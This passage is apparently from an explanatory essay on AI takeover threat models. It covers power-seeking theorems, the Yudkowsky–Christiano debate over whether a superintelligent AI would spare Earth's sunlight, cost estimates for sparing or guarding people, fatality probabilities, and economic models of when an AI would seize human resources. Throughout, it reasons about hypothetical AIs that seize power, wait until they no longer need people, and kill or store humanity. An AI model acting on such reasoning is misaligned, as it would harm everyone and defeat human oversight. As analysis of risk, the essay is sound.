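He finds that the agent is biased toward three kinds of choices: those that leave less to chance, those that keep its desires the same and those that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias toward keeping one's goals, on the ground that dropping a goal does not in itself mean failing to pursue any goal the agent still has.

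These biases can be very slight. Gallow counts a bias toward one of ten options if the probability of choosing it is above 10 per cent. A GreaterWrong entry called *instrumental convergence* suggests a far higher threshold, under which a strategy is convergent if at least 90 per cent of possible goals would lead to it.

Gallow also points out that an agent may not try to get something even if having it would be useful. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to make that much, because he would rather have the time.

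The best reply is that comparing individual plans ignores how many plans there are of each kind. A given plan that starts by gathering energy may be no more likely to be the best than a given plan that doesn't. But suppose an agent can reach only two outcomes with the energy it has, and 98 more if it gathers energy first. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, then 98 per cent of random goals require gathering energy first. This is Gallow's third bias, but in this example it is large rather than slight.

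But a bias toward having more choices can favour dangerous options. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Playing opens up more choices, so an agent with random desires is biased toward pulling the trigger at least once. An attack on humanity could also leave a lot to chance, which Gallow's first bias counts against.

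Counting plans therefore gives good support to the idea that gathering energy is useful for most random goals when it is safe and easy, but much less to the idea that most random goals favour fighting people for it. Gallow also accepts random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks it reasonable to expect that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives.

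### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument for catastrophe conflates three claims. Applied to resources, the first is that resources would help many agents achieve their goals, and the second is that many agents are likely to pursue them. The third is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that nobody has established it.

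For example, he says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without wiping out all their rivals.

Thorstad argues that we learn little about what any actual agent will do by shuffling its rewards. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many crimes he could commit, so most ways of shuffling his values would rank one of them above helping her, but that doesn't make him likely to commit it. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep forever. If the network is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible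 agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer shows that it would avoid being switched off.

One could answer by counting only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. That seems right, but it requires knowing what the agent cares about, so the proof would no longer work without assumptions about the agent's goals.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also criticises the region model. He writes that an agent with no concern for humans would, unsurprisingly, treat them badly. For an agent that does care, the outcome depends on how much weight its designers give to the region where people live. With a high enough weight, resources would flow into that region instead of out of it.

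Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a high weight on the wrong thing gives 1111 instead of 1010. Thorstad says the theorems don't show that designers would get the goal so badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner's answer to arguments like this is that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. Who is right depends on how training shapes an AI's behaviour, and neither the region model nor Turner's 2021 model includes training.

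A better reply to Thorstad's worry about how far an AI would go is that an AI that kept expanding its energy supply could cause a catastrophe, by overheating the Earth or blocking its sunlight, without ever seeking power over anyone. Thorstad's third claim then follows from the second if the AI always wants more energy and nothing else it cares about holds it back. The theorems don't show that a trained AI would always want more energy.

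### Goals that have no use for a Dyson sphere

Many goals don't require unlimited energy. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up resources first would delay the delivery. A goal can also be local, such as keeping one greenhouse at 20 degrees, or satiable, meaning that some finite amount is enough.

If an AI's industry can grow quickly, only strong impatience would stop it from expanding. Suppose its goal is to run as much computing as possible, but it values computing next year 10 per cent less than computing now. If its industry doubles every year, it does better by putting everything into growth for a year, because it can then run twice as much computing at 90 per cent of the value, or 1.8 times the value overall. At that rate of growth, it would stop expanding only if it discounted the future by more than half each year.

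A fixed deadline limits resource acquisition better. Even an industry that doubled every year would need decades to enclose the Sun, so an AI whose goal ended after ten years would have no use for a Dyson sphere. But its industry could still overheat the Earth before the deadline.

Even a satiable goal can leave an AI with a small motive to keep acquiring resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly 1,000 paperclips, has made them, and is 99.9999 per cent sure that it counted correctly. More resources for checking could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. An AI that cared about nothing else would still want them. But the third theorem also applies here, and any other concern that mattered to the AI more than a millionth as much as the whole goal would be enough to stop it.

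### Yudkowsky's case that limited goals don't stay limited

In the MIRI essay on the size of the Sun, Yudkowsky considers an AI designed to be easygoing. One version is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon proposed such agents in 1956. Yudkowsky objects that building a maximiser, an AI that does look for the best plan, can also be a good enough plan. He suggests that a very lazy person might find that creating hard-working genies takes the least effort.

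Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem. Satisficing alone doesn't rule out building a dangerous successor, but this doesn't show that a satisficer would probably build one. A satisficer that looks at easy plans first will fetch the milk long before it considers designing a new AI. For a hard task like curing ageing, though, handing the work to a more capable machine might well be one of the easier plans.

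The risk could also build up over time. If one acceptable plan in a thousand involves building a maximiser, and the satisficer picks at random, it has a 63 per cent chance of building at least one over a thousand independent decisions. The real proportion is unknown. Designers could explicitly rule out such plans, but they would have to recognise them.

Yudkowsky's second argument is that one unlimited desire among a hundred is enough to make an AI acquire resources without limit. He thinks goals that apply to the whole world are simpler than goals limited in space, time and effort, so training that nobody fully controls would probably produce at least one unlimited goal. If each of 100 desires had an independent 5 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one would be 99.4 per cent. But the desires wouldn't be independent, since the same training produced all of them. If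 they tended to be limited or unlimited together, the chance could be much closer to 5 per cent.

The unlimited desire also has to outweigh the AI's other desires. If the AI values a living Earth enough, it will leave a gap in its swarm to let sunlight through. Yudkowsky's reasoning also makes such a gap more likely, because a process that produces a hundred random desires has a hundred chances to produce one that favours people. That desire would still have to favour people in a way they would like, and be strong enough to outweigh the value of the Earth's sunlight to the AI.

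He also argues that companies will replace any AI that is too easygoing, because a more determined one earns more money. He compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because that is how it wins. But Stockfish also shows that an AI can be determined without having unlimited ambition, since its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. Companies have a clear reason to build AIs that persist with difficult tasks, but a less obvious reason to build ones that keep seeking energy after the task is finished.

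### The kind of agent the proofs describe

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must include to test the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. In their view, the model must be able to represent extinction, let the agent dismantle nearly anything, and include at least one way around the restrictions that people place on the agent, such as other agents it can manipulate or the ability to copy itself.

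The bit world meets the first of these conditions but not the last. Nothing in it reacts to the agent, and the agent exists outside it. Kovarik and colleagues warn that each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too hard to analyse rigorously.

Suppose an AI maximises a score that always rises with more resources, doesn't care enough about what is on the Earth, and can gain more resources by taking it than it uses up in doing so. The region model still shows that this AI will take what is on the Earth, however much the rest of the solar system contains. Tipler's argument from abundance therefore fails for such an AI. The proofs don't establish how likely training is to produce one.

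## The dispute over what it would cost an AI to spare the Earth

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's region model, an AI takes the Earth's resources whenever it values using them elsewhere more than it values the state of the Earth. So whether people survive its expansion depends on how much the AI would give up by sparing the Earth and how much it cares about them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the size of the loss hardly matters, because they expect the AI not to care about people at all. Christiano thinks the loss would be so small that an AI with almost any concern for people would accept it.

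### Seventy-seven dollars from a billionaire

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm for the Earth would reduce the energy an AI collects by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods billionaire, for whom the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could send any stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't because he has no reason to.

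Yudkowsky argues that random generosity from someone that rich would not help humanity. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, his money would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more than two billion things to spend it on, so any particular stranger would almost certainly get nothing. Humanity likewise needs the AI to spare the light that falls on one particular planet.

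Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters to the argument. If an AI doesn't care about people, it has no reason to spare their sunlight just because there is plenty elsewhere. If it does care, it doesn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, which is a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

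Yudkowsky and Soares return to this figure in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that keeping forty-one stones in your house would also take almost no effort, yet you almost certainly don't do it. They expect an AI to use 800 billion watts on people only if it prefers the result to everything else it could do with the power.

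The 800 billion watts cover only the energy in people's food. If crops turned 1 per cent of sunlight into food, which is generous, feeding everyone would take 8 × 10¹³ watts of light. That is only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output, but it would be a serious drain on the energy available to an AI that had not yet left the Earth. Even the 800 billion watts are about fifteen times what the world's data centres used in 2025. Keeping people alive would take a negligible share of an AI's energy only after the AI had grown enormously.

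Soares also notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. These arguments work well against the claim that an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone because space is big, but they are much less informative about a real AI, which might not be indifferent. Arnault is an awkward example here, since billionaires do give money to strangers, and Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. People might also try to buy their sunlight from the AI, but the economics of trade doesn't guarantee that they would have enough to offer.

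### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks Soares should talk about quantities. He argues that if killing humanity gains an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than that gain. He thinks the dispute depends on whether an AI would have such a preference, and complains that Soares doesn't address this in his post.

Christiano argues that people spend this sort of money all the time. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on preventing the deaths of people they mostly don't care about. Some people make sacrifices for gods that most others think don't exist. He knows of no model of AI psychology that justifies confidence that an AI would be completely indifferent. He writes that he could accept an estimate of 50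 per cent for the chance that an AI cares slightly, but not 10 per cent.

He still thinks an AI takeover has something like an even chance of killing billions. But he considers an indifferent AI harvesting people less likely than a war between AIs, killings by a weak AI during its takeover, or an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival. Such an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay colonising space, or dislike people.

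Even if an AI could leave Earth its sunlight at little loss to itself, that would not prevent any of these. An AI's willingness to give up a billionth of its resources to spare people won't stop it from killing them if it believes that sparing them raises its chance of losing a war by 1 per cent.

Christiano also expects the side effects of rapid industry to matter much more than a Dyson sphere, which fits the growth models.

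### Soares's answer, and trade with distant civilisations

Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He also expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't foresee long fights over resources.

Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't think that would save the people alive now. Humans who decided to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste, and the result could be very different from the nature they started with. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might build an improved imitation, and Soares counts that as killing us.

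Some proposed reasons for sparing people involve distant civilisations. An AI that expands for long enough might meet aliens who would buy living humans, so it might keep some to sell. Another proposed reason is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something for the other because each can predict how the other reasons. In one version, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps distant strangers because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. Christiano also suggests that a surviving civilisation could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that really had just won couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations.

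Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He says evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. He doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he considers the question minor compared with losing the rest of the universe.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling the public that death is nearly certain would mislead them if it isn't. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he thinks nearly all plausible futures after such a takeover include what he would call death.

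A buyer for humanity might not want what people want. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader points out that some aliens might pay for humans to live freely in their own star system, while others might prefer a perfectly preserved stored copy. An AI that doesn't know who its customers will be has a reason to store people as data, because it could rebuild them later if a buyer paid for it. Trade therefore gives an AI a stronger reason to preserve information about people than to keep them alive.

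### What a gap in the swarm would cost

About half a billionth of the Sun's light hits the Earth at any moment, and everyone in this exchange treats that as roughly the share an AI would give up to keep the Earth sunlit. But the collectors in a Dyson swarm move, so the swarm needs a much larger gap to let that light through.

As a note on the If Anyone Builds It site points out, collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap between ordinary collectors would not stay in line with the planet. The simplest solution is to leave a permanent ring empty, all the way round the Sun in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a single point of light, the ring would have to be as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun. Its share of the sphere would be

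R / d = 6.37 × 10⁶ m / 1.496 × 10¹¹ m ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

or almost 100,000 times the Earth's share of the light.

The Sun is not a point, however. It is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its disc. The beam that carries all this light starts as wide as the Sun and narrows to the width of the Earth. At distance r from the Sun, its radius is

ρ = S × (1 − r/d) + R × (r/d)

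where S is the Sun's radius. At Mercury's distance, where Armstrong and Sandberg put their swarm, ρ is about 430,000 km, or 67 times the Earth's radius. An empty ring wide enough for the whole beam would take up 0.74 per cent of the sphere.

| What the AI leaves for people | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | A thirtieth of a cent |
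| Only the light that hits the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A hole at Mercury's distance that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A ring one Earth wide | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| A ring at Mercury's distance for the whole beam | 0.74 per cent | $1.3 billion |

The crudest way of sparing the Earth's light therefore gives up about sixteen million times as much sunlight as Yudkowsky's figure suggests. Most of this loss is avoidable, because nearly all the light that passes through the ring misses the Earth, and a second band of collectors just beyond the Earth's orbit could catch it.

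The outer band would need about a tenth as much collector area as the whole inner swarm to catch all of it. Each square metre would receive about 680 watts, compared with 9,000 at Mercury's distance. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, an outer collector would take about five weeks to supply the energy needed to lift its own material, compared with 2.7 days for an inner one. The band would therefore be worth building for an AI that plans to run its swarm for billions of years.

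The AI could also make the gap smaller by turning each collector edge-on while it crosses the beam, which would let the light through. A collector at Mercury's distance overtakes the Earth once every 116 days and takes at most about six and a half hours to cross. With this method, the swarm would lose only the 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the third row of the table.

Very light collectors make it easier still, because the push of sunlight lets them orbit more slowly. At Mercury's distance, a sheet of about 0.85 grams per square metre, just above Wright's limit, would orbit the Sun in exactly one year. A hole among such sheets could therefore follow the Earth without any collector turning aside.

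With good engineering, the AI would lose close to half a billionth of the Sun's light, but it would have to build extra collectors, maintain the arrangement for as long as people need it, and aim the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that all of this takes resources and effort, but an AI able to enclose the Sun could certainly do it.

### What delay would cost

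Lost sunlight matters most to an AI that intends to stay in the solar system. An AI that wants to reach other galaxies would lose much more by waiting. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give this as a reason why an AI wouldn't go straight to space and leave the Earth alone. They argue that sparing the Earth would delay the AI, and that galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

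*The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* explains that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits where anyone can ever visit. Something that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now about 16.5 billion light-years away. If it left a year later, it would fall one light-year short of that. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe lost in each year of delay is about

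3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. An AI that never left the solar system would lose about the same share, since the Sun has around five billion years left and would waste a year's light while the AI waited.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agrees that delay is probably the main drawback for the AI. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that keeping people alive would slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. In his scenario, the AI builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pauses to move people into them, and then does what it likes with the planet. Leaving the Earth itself in good condition would take longer. In a comment on the same piece, he puts that delay at under three years and probably under one.

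| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| Two days | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A century | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of between two days and five and a half years. He and Greenblatt may be guessing far too low, but even a century's delay would use up only about two parts in a hundred million of the AI's potential resources. A patient AI without rivals would therefore give up very little by sparing people, even if the estimate is off by a large factor.

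The argument that an AI would lose little by sparing the Earth fails if the AI is impatient. If an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it wants by almost a thousandth, which is over fifty million times the value of the galaxies it loses. People who plan investments usually discount the future by more than 1 per cent a year. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover, because it would have to wait for the benefits, and would be readier to make a deal with humans instead.

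The claim that an AI would lose little by sparing the Earth also fails when several AIs compete, because each could lose a large share of resources to the others by delaying even briefly. If they could all agree to wait, none would lose much. Greenblatt counts a failure to agree as one of the main ways slight concern for people might not save them.

### What guarding people would cost

An AI that spared people would also have to stop them from building a rival AI, which Soares thinks would be harder than killing them. Shulman replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the guards wouldn't use much more energy than the humans' own bodies do.

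Shulman's estimate is too optimistic for today's chips. By Sharma's figures, a machine with the computing power of one brain uses about 10,000 watts, so ten guards for each of eight billion people would use 8 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is a thousand times what human bodies use and about forty times humanity's present energy supply. If chips became as efficient as the brain, ten guards per person would need 200 watts, and Shulman's estimate would be about right.

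For an AI with a complete swarm, even the inefficient guards would use only two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. This supports Christiano's view that guarding would take a trivial share of a very powerful AI's resources. An AI that still depended on the Earth's power stations wouldn't have enough power to run these guards.

The guards might also fail. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. But if that trouble meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be an expected loss more than twice as large as giving up the Earth's sunlight. The security risk could therefore easily outweigh the lost sunlight, and nobody has a good way to estimate that risk.

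A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that the AI could destroy humanity's technology and leave the people alone, since eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter concedes that most of them would die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains for food.

### What caring slightly means

"Caring slightly" could mean that an AI is willing to use a small share of its resources on people, however rich it becomes. Such an AI would almost certainly save humanity. It could also mean that the AI attaches some small value to people and compares this with whatever else it could get for the same resources, in which case it might well not save them.

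A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares the second kind of AI to someone buying fruit. A person who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies, and an AI of this kind would compare a living Earth with everything it could build there.

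Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's site, imagines an AI that assigns −1 to killing a person and +1,000 to having a star for its own purposes. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader suggests that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone.

An AI willing to give up as many as eight million stars for humanity would certainly give up the Earth's sunlight, which is a tiny fraction of one star's output, or even the whole Sun. But the reachable universe contains several billion large galaxies, so each year of delay loses about one of them, with around a hundred billion stars. At that rate, the AI would lose eight million stars in about 40 minutes, so it would refuse to wait an hour for people to get out of the way.

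In response to the fruit comparison, Greenblatt says he means the first kind of caring, which he thinks is quite natural. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, or wipe out aliens to take their planet when they would give up so little by leaving them alone. His critics accept that humans behave this way but see no reason to expect it of an AI. One of them thinks an advanced mind would be badly handicapped if it set aside a fixed share of its resources for a minor aim, regardless of what else it could do with them.

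A third possibility is that an AI respects people's boundaries without valuing how many people there are. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that such an AI would never create humans if there weren't any, but would avoid violating the boundaries of any it found. The region model can't represent this restraint because it scores only the final state of the universe, not how the agent reached it. An AI trained on human writing might plausibly learn such a rule, but it is much less clear whether the rule would survive as the AI redesigned itself.

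A small preference could also work against human survival. An AI might care slightly about making the Earth beautiful, or about maximising the number of law-abiding citizens, and pursue either aim in a way that killed everyone. It might value whales and chimpanzees as much as humans, in which case putting people in shelters wouldn't be enough and the AI would have to preserve whole ecosystems. If sparing humanity takes so few resources that a tiny preference could determine the outcome, tiny harmful preferences matter too. Greenblatt accepts this, but considers an active wish to kill people unlikely.

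Soares argues that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. When a commenter offered today's language models as evidence against this, he answered that predicting how a caring person would write is not good evidence of caring. He also expects that whatever these models do care about would diverge from what people want under extreme optimisation. The commenter replied that companies now train models to prefer some kinds of answers, so the models no longer merely predict text. This reply weakens Soares's point about prediction more than his point about extreme optimisation.

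### The probabilities

Christiano and Greenblatt have both given numerical estimates of what would happen to people after an AI takeover. Greenblatt's notes define a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals that they mostly keep. The notes count AIs as misaligned if they act flagrantly against their developers' intentions. The figures below all assume that a takeover happens, so someone who thought one 20 per cent likely would divide them by five to account for that.

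| Estimate | Outcome, given an AI takeover | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, original | AI kills more than 99% of people | 50% |
| Greenblatt, original | AI kills everyone | 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised | AI kills more than half of people | 40% |
| Greenblatt, revised | AI kills more than 99% of people | 20% |
| Greenblatt, later notes | AI causes human extinction within 300 years | 25% |

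In the later notes, Greenblatt also estimates that about half of all living people would die on average. This average combines a 25 per cent chance of extinction, in which everyone dies, with a 75 per cent chance of other outcomes, in which he expects about 35 per cent of people to die.

His definitions affect the numbers too. In the original estimate, he didn't count people as killed if the AI froze their brains and revived them later, or if it let them live out a normal lifespan with no future for civilisation afterwards. In the later notes, being turned into software by an AI counts as death if the person would still object on reflection.

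The notes also divide the deaths by cause. Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He gives an 8 per cent chance that many people die because AIs actively want to kill them or do something equally bad to them. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. In a later comment he was more pessimistic, giving a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people and a 25 per cent chance of something like extinction.

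He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so the numbers are best read as a summary of his opinions. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. If they do, he sees about a 15 per cent chance that impatience, competition or neglect would make the motive useless. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives about a 72 per cent chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough to protect people from industrial expansion.

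In the later comment, he gives separate estimates for two motives. He thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, without any trade, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, but only if they care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for something else. At the rate calculated above, one ten-billionth of their resources would allow a delay of a little over six months. That would be ample time to move people into shelters, on Greenblatt's estimate, but it might not be enough to save the Earth's environment.

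The reader who proposed the −1 and +1,000 values agrees with Greenblatt about how much sunlight the Earth receives, but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from possible trade with aliens. If 12 per cent replaces Greenblatt's 85 per cent in the same calculation, people have about a 10 per cent chance of being protected from the AI's industry.

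## Economic models of taking or leaving what humans hold as resources run out

An AI might leave people alone because it cares about them, wants to trade with them or fears their resistance. It could weigh all of these reasons against what it would gain by taking what they have. By a simple economic rule, it takes what humans hold when

V > C + L

V is what the holding is worth to the AI. C is what the AI would use up or risk by taking it. L is what the AI would gain by leaving it, such as goods that people would sell or, if the AI cares about them, their welfare.

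V is easy to overestimate because it depends on what else the AI could use. If the AI could put the same solar panels on an empty field next door, taking an inhabited field gains it only the difference in power between the two, even if the inhabited field would yield a lot. Economists call this marginal value, meaning how much better off one more unit makes someone, given what they already have. When the empty fields run out, the marginal value of the inhabited field rises to everything it can yield.

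### Which deposits an AI would use first

An AI with several sources to choose from would normally start with the one that takes the least effort. Chakravorty and Krulce (1994), in *Heterogeneous Demand and Order of Resource Extraction*, trace this result to papers from 1967 and 1976. If deposits differ only in how much effort they take to extract, the best plan is to use the easiest first, because putting off the harder work leaves more to use in the meantime.

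Kemp and Long (1980), in *On Two Folk Theorems Concerning the Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, found that the rule that the cheapest deposits are extracted first can fail if extraction uses up something that would serve just as well as the resource itself. But Chakravorty and Krulce cite a later proof that the rule still holds if people can turn the extracted resource into capital and store it. An AI that turned ore into machines would be doing this, so the rule probably applies to it.

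Much of the effort of using rock and metal in space goes into lifting them against gravity, which takes an average of 3GM/5R joules per kilogram.

| Source | Mass (10²⁴ kg) | Energy per kilogram (millions of joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.002 | Less than 0.1 |
| The Moon | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| Mercury | 0.33 | 5.4 |
| Mars | 0.64 | 7.6 |
| Venus | 4.9 | 32 |
| The Earth | 6.0 | 37 |
| Jupiter | 1,900 | 1,100 |
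| Heavy elements from the Sun | About 28,000 | 14,000,000 |

The Earth takes more energy per kilogram to dismantle than any other rocky body, so an AI building in space would dismantle it last. This might not protect people for long, because the other rocky bodies in the table together weigh only about as much as the Earth, and the moons of the outer planets would add only about a tenth to that. If the total amount of rock an industry had used doubled every year, it would need the whole Earth one year after using up the rest.

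The order is different for a factory on the Earth's surface, because the nearest mine would be easier to use than an asteroid. Human ownership can also lead an AI to leave a deposit until later, because it may have to fight for the deposit and may lose a trading partner by taking it.

### Early growth, the middle period and exhaustion

The rule's implications change as an AI's industry grows. The following argument is inferred from the rule and the growth figures, not taken from the literature.

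At the start, everything the AI needs is on Earth, and much of it belongs to people. Their power stations and chip factories are worth most to the AI at this stage, because growth compounds. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every year and is already as large as humanity's. Seizing everything people have built would double its size and put it a year ahead. Once its industry is a thousand times as large as humanity's, the same seizure would put it only about half a day ahead.

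But C and L are highest at the start, when people can still fight back and the AI still needs them to run mines and repair power lines. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates that taking control is worthwhile for an AI when the one-time cost is below a threshold, which is higher for more patient AIs. In Lifland's account of *AI 2027*, the AIs wait until they are nearly certain they could survive without people. The rule therefore implies that people are in the most danger after the AI stops needing them and before it has much industry in space.

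In a middle period, the AI can build in space and can reach far more material than its machines can process. A robot used to clear a city could instead be making more robots on the Moon, so the city is worth taking only if its advantage over the best unoccupied site outweighs the effort of clearing it. For most purposes, it probably wouldn't. However, a biological weapon might make that effort very small, and a slight advantage of human land over unoccupied land could then be enough.

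The middle period protects people only if the AI also stops expanding on Earth. That period might never come if the AI's factories fill the planet before the AI learns to build in space.

Suppose the AI has finished its Dyson swarm except for a gap that lets sunlight through to the Earth. With other resources exhausted, it has no easier source to replace that light, so V is now the light's full value. C has fallen because the machines that built the swarm are no longer needed for more urgent work. The AI will close the gap unless it cares about people or they have something to offer it.

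### Goals that value each unit equally and goals with diminishing returns

An AI that values every unit of energy equally values the Earth's sunlight the same however much energy it already has. During the middle period, it leaves that sunlight alone only because it has easier ways to grow. Once those run out, it no longer has a reason to delay taking the sunlight.

Other goals have diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. A common model makes the AI's satisfaction rise with the logarithm of its resources. The table shows what such an AI would gain by adding the 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that strike the Earth to the power it already has.

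| Power the AI already has | Gain if it values each watt equally | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times humanity's use (2 × 10¹⁴ watts) | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |
| 10²⁰ watts | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0017 |
| The rest of the Sun's output | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Suppose the logarithmic AI also cares slightly about people, and their survival is worth a millionth of a point to it. Once it has more than about 1.7 × 10²³ watts, taking their sunlight would gain it less than that, so it lets them keep it. It would reach this level about eleven doublings before its swarm was complete. Even a tiny concern for people can therefore be enough for the AI to spare them once it has enough energy, although it would have sacrificed them when it had less.

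Diminishing returns alone wouldn't protect humans. An AI with logarithmic utility and no concern for people would still gain a little from taking the last of the sunlight. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses a simple model in which the strong can take anything from the weak. In that model, an AI stronger than every human takes everything if it would still benefit from one more unit of resources after it had all the rest. If it has a use for only part of what exists, some remains for others.

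Gans adds that technology affects which resources an AI can use. A paperclip maker that can work only with metal has no use for forests. But it can invest in ways to make paperclips from other materials, and it will keep investing as long as each additional unit brings in more than one unit of new resources. A material the AI can't use now may therefore become a target later.

### What comparative advantage promises

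L would be large if people could make something the AI wanted. Some economists expect this because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky explains the principle in his MIRI essay on sparing the Earth's sunlight, using two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Task | Freedonia | Sylvania |
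|---|---|---|
| Make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Get 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Get 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but in the time it takes to make one hotdog it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog benefits both countries, and they trade at two.

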